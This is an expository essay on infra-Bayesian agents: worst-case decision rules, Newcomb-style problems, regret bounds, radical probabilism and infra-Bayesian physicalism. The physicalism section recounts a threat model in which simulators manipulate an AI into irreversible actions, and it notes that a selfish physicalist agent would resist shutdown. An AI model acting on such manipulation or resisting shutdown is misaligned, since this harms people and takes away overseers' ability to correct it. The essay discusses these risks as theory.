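An infra-Bayesian agent rates each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest rating. For a policy π and an incomplete model M, the rating is

V(π) = min over μ in M of E[U | μ, π],

where U is utility.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays a dollar with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, and an opponent may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent plays the second machine because it guarantees an average of at least 40 cents a round, compared with 30 cents for the first. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior over the probabilities. It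 plays the first machine if it is sure that they are 0.7 and 0.4, and the second if its prior is uniform.

The rule would be paralysing if the agent assumed the worst about everything it could imagine. Instead, the agent has a prior over incomplete models, takes the minimum inside each one and averages the results:

V(π) = w₁ · (minimum over M₁) + w₂ · (minimum over M₂) + …

Suppose an investment gains between 8 and 12 dollars under a model with weight 0.9, and loses up to 10 dollars under a model with weight 0.1. An agent that considered only the worst case overall would expect to lose 10 dollars and refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent values the investment at 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.20 dollars and accepts. As the agent observes evidence against one of the models, that model's weight falls. The agent remains pessimistic only about what the remaining models don't specify.

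### Newcomb's problem

Omega, the reliable predictor from the earlier examples, offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only the first. The second box contains 1,000 dollars. The first contains 1,000,000 dollars if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. People who take only the first box leave with a million dollars, while those who take both leave with a thousand. But the contents are already fixed when you choose, so causal decision theory, which considers only what your choice can cause, recommends taking both.

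The infra-Bayesian agent's model leaves Omega's prediction open. With the ordinary payoffs, the worst case for taking one box is an empty box, worth 0, and the worst case for taking both is 1,000 dollars, so the agent would take both. Kosoy and Appel add the assumption that a false prediction leads to infinite utility:

| Your choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Minimum |
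|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The minimum now always occurs when the prediction is correct, so the agent takes one box. The agent never observes anything that contradicts the assumption, because a reliable predictor never makes a false prediction. Kosoy told AXRP that she had introduced the infinity ad hoc. She and Appel later replaced it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an event that is impossible under the hypothesis. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the calculation stays the same.

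Counterfactual mugging also requires care in updating. Suppose the stakes are again 100 and 10,000 dollars, and Omega asks for payment on heads. If you saw heads and simply updated every distribution in the set, you would forget the tails branch and refuse to pay. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution: a scale, which records how probable the observed branch was, and an offset, which records the value of the branches that did not occur.

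After heads, the scale is ½ in both cases. The offset is 5,000 dollars (half of 10,000) if Omega predicted payment, and 0 if it predicted refusal. If the agent pays, the case where Omega predicted refusal counts as infinitely good, because that prediction would be false. The minimum therefore comes from the other case, and is ½ × (−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 dollars. If the agent refuses, the minimum is 0. The agent therefore pays, as it would have chosen to do before the toss.

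The method fails when the situation that the prediction is about never arises, so the prediction is never tested. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first box is transparent, and Omega fills it only if it predicts that you would take just that box on seeing it full. If Omega wrongly expects you to take both, it leaves the box empty, and you can't prove it wrong because you never see the box full. So in the worst case the box is empty, whatever you intend to do. If Omega instead predicts what you would do on seeing the box empty, the method works, because taking only the empty box would falsify the prediction that left it empty.

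Aryal and colleagues simulated Newcomb's problem with 10 dollars in the first box and 1 in the second. Taking one box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and their agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But they had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so any program that compared the expected reward of each policy would have done as well.

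### Regret against a guaranteed value

Kosoy wants such agents to satisfy a version of the regret bound. Regret usually compares an agent's reward with what it could get if it knew the true environment. Infra-Bayesian regret instead uses the reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the true incomplete model but not the details that model leaves open. If that guaranteed value is V per round, the regret after T rounds is T × V minus the agent's expected total reward.

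In the example with two slot machines, V is 40 cents. Suppose the first machine happens to pay 70% of the time and the second 40%. An agent that always plays the second earns about 400 dollars in 1,000 rounds and has no infra-Bayesian regret, although the first machine would have paid about 700. An infra-Bayesian bound therefore protects an agent against bad luck and opponents but doesn't require it to exploit good luck.

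*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this definition to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the result. Each arm has a fixed but unknown convex set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one from the set each round. For a large class of these problems, which includes bandits with linear rewards, Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T. No algorithm can achieve a better rate even for ordinary bandits, so leaving part of the world unspecified does not worsen the rate at which regret grows with time.

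With finitely many arms, the older algorithm Exp3 is already enough, because it earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have earned, and that arm earns at least the guaranteed value. The new bounds matter when there are too many arms to try each one.

According to Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds in 2025 for decisions with more complex observations, including reinforcement learning with a finite table of states, but did not address computing time.

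*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy 2025) evaluates a learner by its mistakes instead of its rewards. For example, the learner might try to predict a car's motion while assuming nothing about the driver. In each round it names a set of possible outcomes, which must include what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out, so the learner can't succeed by listing everything. Depending on the collection of hypotheses, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. This theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the collection, though that hypothesis can be partial.

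Partial hypotheses can take much longer to learn than ordinary hypotheses that each predict a single outcome. With 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, a learner can keep its mistakes to 9 or fewer, because each mistake can rule out half of those remaining. For partial hypotheses, an example is a set of 1,000 switches, one of which always turns on a light, while the others may or may not. The learner can be wrong 999 times, because if it predicts "on" for a switch and the light stays off, it rules out only that switch. If it predicts "on or off" for the switch that always works, it makes a mistake without finding out.

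### What an efficient learner can do

In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first bound of this kind for a polynomial-time algorithm. In their setting, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, each of any dimension. Rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. They also exclude equations whose solutions barely touch the ball of outcomes.

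The algorithm starts with a very small region of arm–outcome pairs that it treats as possible. It picks the arm whose worst outcome in the region is best. Because the region leaves out many possible outcomes, the estimate of that arm's worst outcome tends to be optimistic. If the arm does as well as estimated, the agent loses little. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region to include it, and this can happen only about log T times.

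In the simplest version, the agent plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, and its regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). A better version checks after every round and moves on once the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the rate to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak proved the weaker bound mostly themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement using their notes.

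Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, is enough to do this, and so is letting the arms form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best arm is easy for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

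These results are far from covering a general agent. In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the current round, so the agent never faces a trap. Kosoy has written that even ordinary Bayesian theory has efficient algorithms with proven guarantees only for limited collections of hypotheses, such as environments with few states. No such algorithms can exist for some rich collections, such as the set of all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time. She expected a useful collection to exist somewhere in between, since deep learning succeeds at so many tasks, but could only speculate about what it looks like.

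### Tests against Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent in May 2026 and compared it with Bayesian ones. In their main experiment, one of two arms pays a dollar 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000 dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better but assigns no single probability to the world being risky. The results below use ordinary regret, measured against the best policy for the true world.

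| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent beats only a Bayesian agent that gives a 1% chance to something that happens 99% of the time. With an accurate prior, the Bayesian agent does equally well in mostly risky worlds and far better in mostly safe ones. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world costs 40 cents on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to choose the worse arm about 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds are linear, much weaker than the √T bounds of the theoretical results.

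### Radical probabilism

Demski thinks infra-Bayesianism corrects only one of two faults in Bayesian theory. He set out this view in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he also wrote that he considered it "mostly settled" how an agent should reason about what would happen if it acted differently, though he had not yet worked out a detailed theory. Infra-Bayesianism lets hypotheses be partial. Radical probabilism, which Demski defends, lets rational beliefs change without a Bayesian update on an observed proposition, as when you sleep on a question and wake with a firmer view but no new evidence. Demski regards these as independent ways to generalise Bayesianism and wants a theory that includes both.

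Kosoy replied that her metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their outputs, already covers the unusual updates. On her account, a radical update is equivalent to an ordinary update on "secret evidence", which computations supply. Suppose an agent gives a bridge a 50% chance of holding, runs a simulation, and then raises its estimate to 90%. Someone who sees only the agent's beliefs about the bridge will see a jump without an observation to explain it, but the agent has updated on the simulation's output.

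Demski agreed that one can describe radical updates this way, but he wanted a theory that doesn't require specifying the hidden evidence. Logical induction rules out only patterns of updating that a trader could exploit. A logical inductor's new beliefs are whatever balanced prices its search finds, and more than one set of prices may balance. The inductor has no prior proposition to update on, and one can invent evidence that would justify the change only after the search has found the new beliefs.

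He also asked whether a metacognitive agent could imitate any radical reasoner by watching a program that runs it. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could, but conceded that treating every hypothesis as an opaque program would make learning slow and require a lot of computation. She suggested giving hypotheses some visible structure. Her answer suggests that her framework can represent radical updates, but not that it can do so efficiently.

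Kosoy questioned why an agent should care about traders who could exploit its beliefs if its environment offers no such trades. She thinks standards for belief should follow from standards for action. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that arguments from exploitation keep leading to properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

They then tested their disagreement with the example of an agent that wants only for someone to press a button at some point, however late. Demski argued informally that an agent choosing actions by a logical inductor's conditional expectations would eventually press it, and that a theory of rationality should allow such goals. Kosoy doubted that goals with no time limit make sense and asked for a theorem. She said a theory that kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more goals would convince her. Demski did not claim that logical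 induction was that theory, but he suspected that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, perhaps a market with separate buying and selling prices.

The 2017 theorem already combines much of what Kosoy and Demski each want for forecasting. Its forecaster is a market, so its successive forecasts need not be Bayesian updates of one another, and it learns incomplete models. Neither has extended this to an agent that takes actions and has a bound on its regret.

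## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the agent's place in the world

An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent is modeled as separate from its world, sending out actions and receiving observations. Its hypotheses describe only how the observations depend on the actions. An embedded agent is a physical object that someone built and that an accident could destroy, but these hypotheses don't represent it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel instead treat the agent as a program that the universe may or may not run. Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism.

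### Simplicity from two standpoints

AIXI prefers simple hypotheses, and it measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that predicts its observations from its actions. Physicists also prefer simple theories, but they judge simplicity by the equations for particles or fields, which don't specify what a particular agent observes. If AIXI sees the world through a camera, it must add "bridge rules" to these equations to predict the pixels. These rules locate the agent in the universe and translate the state of the fields into what the camera records. Kosoy and Appel expect them to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do.

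Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. "All pixels are black" is a short phrase in the language of observations, so AIXI gives some weight to the hypothesis that the constants of physics change whenever the camera goes dark. If describing this exception takes 10 extra bits, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the probability of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the towel lands can count against it. A description in the language of physics would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. If that took 10,000 bits, the hypothesis would be too improbable to matter.

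Long hypotheses can also be slow to learn. In the password example, going from 20 bits to 40 multiplies the number of guesses by about a million. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining how reasoners came to exist.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described a more serious danger, first raised by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in another possible universe could simulate an AI's observations and record them somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this made the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, the AI would judge itself 2¹⁰⁰ times more likely to be in the simulation than in our world. The simulators could then feed it a false prediction that leads it to do something irreversible here.

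### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical world and the outputs of programs. It doesn't describe the world from any particular observer's point of view, so it needs no bridge rules. The agent locates itself by applying a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to the joint belief, which determines what programs the universe runs. The universe counts as running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

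Take a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that shows a digit. The agent leaves the output completely open and has one of three beliefs about the screen:

| The screen | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Does the universe run the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | Shows 0 | Shows 1 | Yes |
| Always shows 0 | Shows 0 | Shows 0 | Not necessarily |
| Copies it 60% of the time, otherwise shows a coin toss | Shows 0 with probability 80% | Shows 0 with probability 20% | With probability at least 60% |

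The transform pairs each possibility with the set of outputs that the physical world leaves open. The set {0} means that the world fixes the output at 0, so the program runs. The set {0, 1} means that the program doesn't run. A set is allowed only if replacing the output with any other member, while keeping the screen the same, still gives something the hypothesis permits. The set {0, 1} passes this test with the constant screen but fails with the copying screen, because replacing 0 with 1 would pair an output of 1 with a screen that shows 0. In the third case, the two distributions over what the screen shows overlap by 40%, so the probability that the program doesn't run is at most 40%.

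The test needs an incomplete model. A Bayesian might give each output a probability of 50%. Replacing every 0 with a 1 would then make the output certain to be 1, which contradicts the 50%, so {0, 1} would fail the test even for the constant screen. Kosoy has pointed out that under Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program counts as running.

The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. Suppose the code could respond to the sight of a red room by raising either the left hand or the right. If this choice would change the physical world, the universe runs the code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Under a hypothesis in which the universe never runs the agent, the agent's choices make no difference, so it can plan for the other hypotheses. Kosoy and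 Appel think simulators could still attack such an agent, but without its advantage on bridge rules, the simulation hypothesis would no longer overwhelm the true one.

### Goals about computations

AIXI's rewards depend on what it observes, so it can't directly value the welfare of someone it never sees. A physicalist agent's utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own code on the experience of a warm bath. An agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run a computation of physics with many paperclips in it. All physicalist agents have goals about the same kind of thing, so it is clear what it means for two of them to share a goal, even if they have different sensors.

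One consequence is that a simulated paperclip is worth as much as a physical one. Another is that the number of identical copies doesn't matter. Kosoy defended the second claim to Filan by asking when one computer becomes two. Two servers in separate rooms look like they run two copies of a program, but it is much less clear whether a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors runs one copy or two.

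The agent chooses a policy by applying the worst-case rule to the possibilities in which its code follows each candidate policy. It takes responsibility only for copies with real memories, meaning that the universe also ran the code at every earlier stage of the remembered history. UDT would naturally cover copies with implanted memories too, but Kosoy and Appel exclude them because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

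### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Even when the screen always shows 0, the set {0} remains allowed alongside {0, 1}, because any description of the world might leave something out, such as a chip behind the screen that computes the bit. Kosoy and Appel wanted added detail to narrow the agent's uncertainty without introducing new possibilities. Since a more detailed description can always reveal another running program, the coarse one has to allow from the start that any program might be running.

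Combined with the worst-case rule, this has a disturbing result. Suppose a happy life adds 10 to an agent's utility and a miserable life subtracts 50, and the agent can create either, both or neither. The agent can never rule out that the miserable life is already running somewhere beneath the physics it knows about, and a second copy would not change its utility. The worst case is therefore −50 whether it creates nobody or only the miserable life, and −40 if it creates both. The agent is indifferent to creating the miserable life and will do so in exchange for any benefit.

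The monotonicity principle is the general constraint that running more programs can never make an outcome worse. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which makes it harder to get the agent to shut down. But most people think that adding a life of pure suffering makes a world worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that this view conflicts with the principle. Their preferred explanation was that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle and humans are not perfect physicalists. A year later Kosoy called the conflict the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

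*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the problem comes from infra-Bayesianism itself, not just from physicalism. In its example, an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. If the agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, it will assume that countless copies of this torture already exist. It will then accept the trade if extra copies matter less and less. Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's beliefs leave open that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption so that more detailed descriptions behave well. She conjectured that this was important for learning, but didn't know whether it was necessary.

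### A transform that can rule programs out

A later edit to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a "seemingly satisfactory solution to monotonicity". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), written by Marcus Ogren with mathematics by Kosoy, describes this solution. A new "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the physical world determines as little as possible about the outputs of programs. A program then runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For the screen that always shows 0, the transform discards {0} and keeps {0, 1}, so the program doesn't run.

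If the agent in the example above has no reason to think that either life is already running, creating nobody is now worth 0, creating only the miserable life −50, creating both lives −40, and creating only the happy life 10. The agent therefore creates only the happy life, as most people would want.

Hypotheses still have to satisfy a consistency condition. An agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it. If a machine starts a second program only when the first one outputs 1, the universe must run the first program too.

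The conservative transform loses some of the good behaviour that the original transform was designed to have. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output and there is only one possible physical state. The conservative transform concludes that the program is certainly not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform concludes that the program is certainly running. The new information should have narrowed the possibilities, but it reversed the conclusion instead. Kosoy and Appel had considered this kind of workaround in 2021, called it "cheap", and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

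Nobody has yet shown how much damage it does. Kosoy thinks the old principle still describes a limit on learning: an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that one isn't. An agent can now want a miserable life not to exist, but because of this limit it may never be able to confirm that the life doesn't exist.

### What the proofs cover

Kosoy and Appel proved their results for finitely many programs and physical states. One result is that applying the original transform a second time adds nothing to the first application. They also checked the theory against ordinary problems in which the agent is separate from its environment. Each policy has the same expected loss after the problem is translated into physicalist form. This holds even if the agent has a computer, provided that the computer's programs don't involve the agent. For a selfish agent, the expected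 losses can differ when a predictor such as Omega simulates it, because the agent counts the simulation as part of its own life.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform always produces a belief that meets the consistency condition, and that it can produce every such belief. Nobody has shown that either transform is the only reasonable one. The rule about real memories is also tentative, though one result supports it.

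Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no regret bounds. Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be possible: if the agent could run an experiment, without losing anything, that would reveal which universe it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025 Ogren still described the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in the theory.

### Learning about computations

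Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. Traps can make facts about the physical world impossible to learn, so the definition covers only facts about computations, which an agent can usually test safely.

The agent first spends a training period running whatever programs it likes, with no access to the outside world, and then writes a program that will control its behaviour there. It has a fixed prior that says what to believe about the physical world given the outputs of programs. It has to learn the outputs. If L(τ) is its expected loss after a training period of length τ, and L\*(τ) is the lowest expected loss available to an agent that knew the true hypothesis about computations, Kosoy requires roughly that

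(1/N) · Σ (L(τ) − L\*(τ)) ≤ ε(N),

where the sum runs over the N shortest training periods and ε(N) shrinks to zero as N grows. This is a regret bound in which computing time takes the place of days of experience.

Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between two doors that lock behind it. Under its prior, the left door has a 70% chance of paying if a certain slow program outputs 1 and a 30% chance if it outputs 0. The right door pays whenever the left doesn't. An agent with enough time runs the program and picks the better door. It will still end up behind the wrong door 30% of the time, but under the definition this doesn't count against the agent, since no computation could have helped.

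With less time, the agent has to choose before the program finishes, so it needs a probability for the output of an unfinished computation. Logical induction and optimal predictors were built to supply such probabilities. Under Kosoy's definition, these probabilities matter only through their effect on the agent's losses, and there is no requirement for programs that never halt. As with optimal predictors, random sampling matters because if the agent chose its test cases by a fixed rule, then in the worst case the computations would behave differently on exactly those cases than on the rest.

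The definition also bears on counterlogical mugging, in which Omega's offer depends on a digit of pi. Kosoy argues that an agent satisfying the definition would refuse to pay if Omega kept using the same digit as the agent's computing time grew, but would pay if Omega used a new digit each time. She thinks this arguably resolves the tension Demski noticed between learning and choosing a policy in advance, though she has not worked out exactly when the agent would pay.

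The definition ignores the side effects of programs the agent runs in training, so that the agent can experiment freely. It would not count even a detailed simulation of a suffering person, which is awkward in a theory whose goals all concern which computations exist. Kosoy's proposal includes neither an algorithm that meets the definition nor a proof that one exists.
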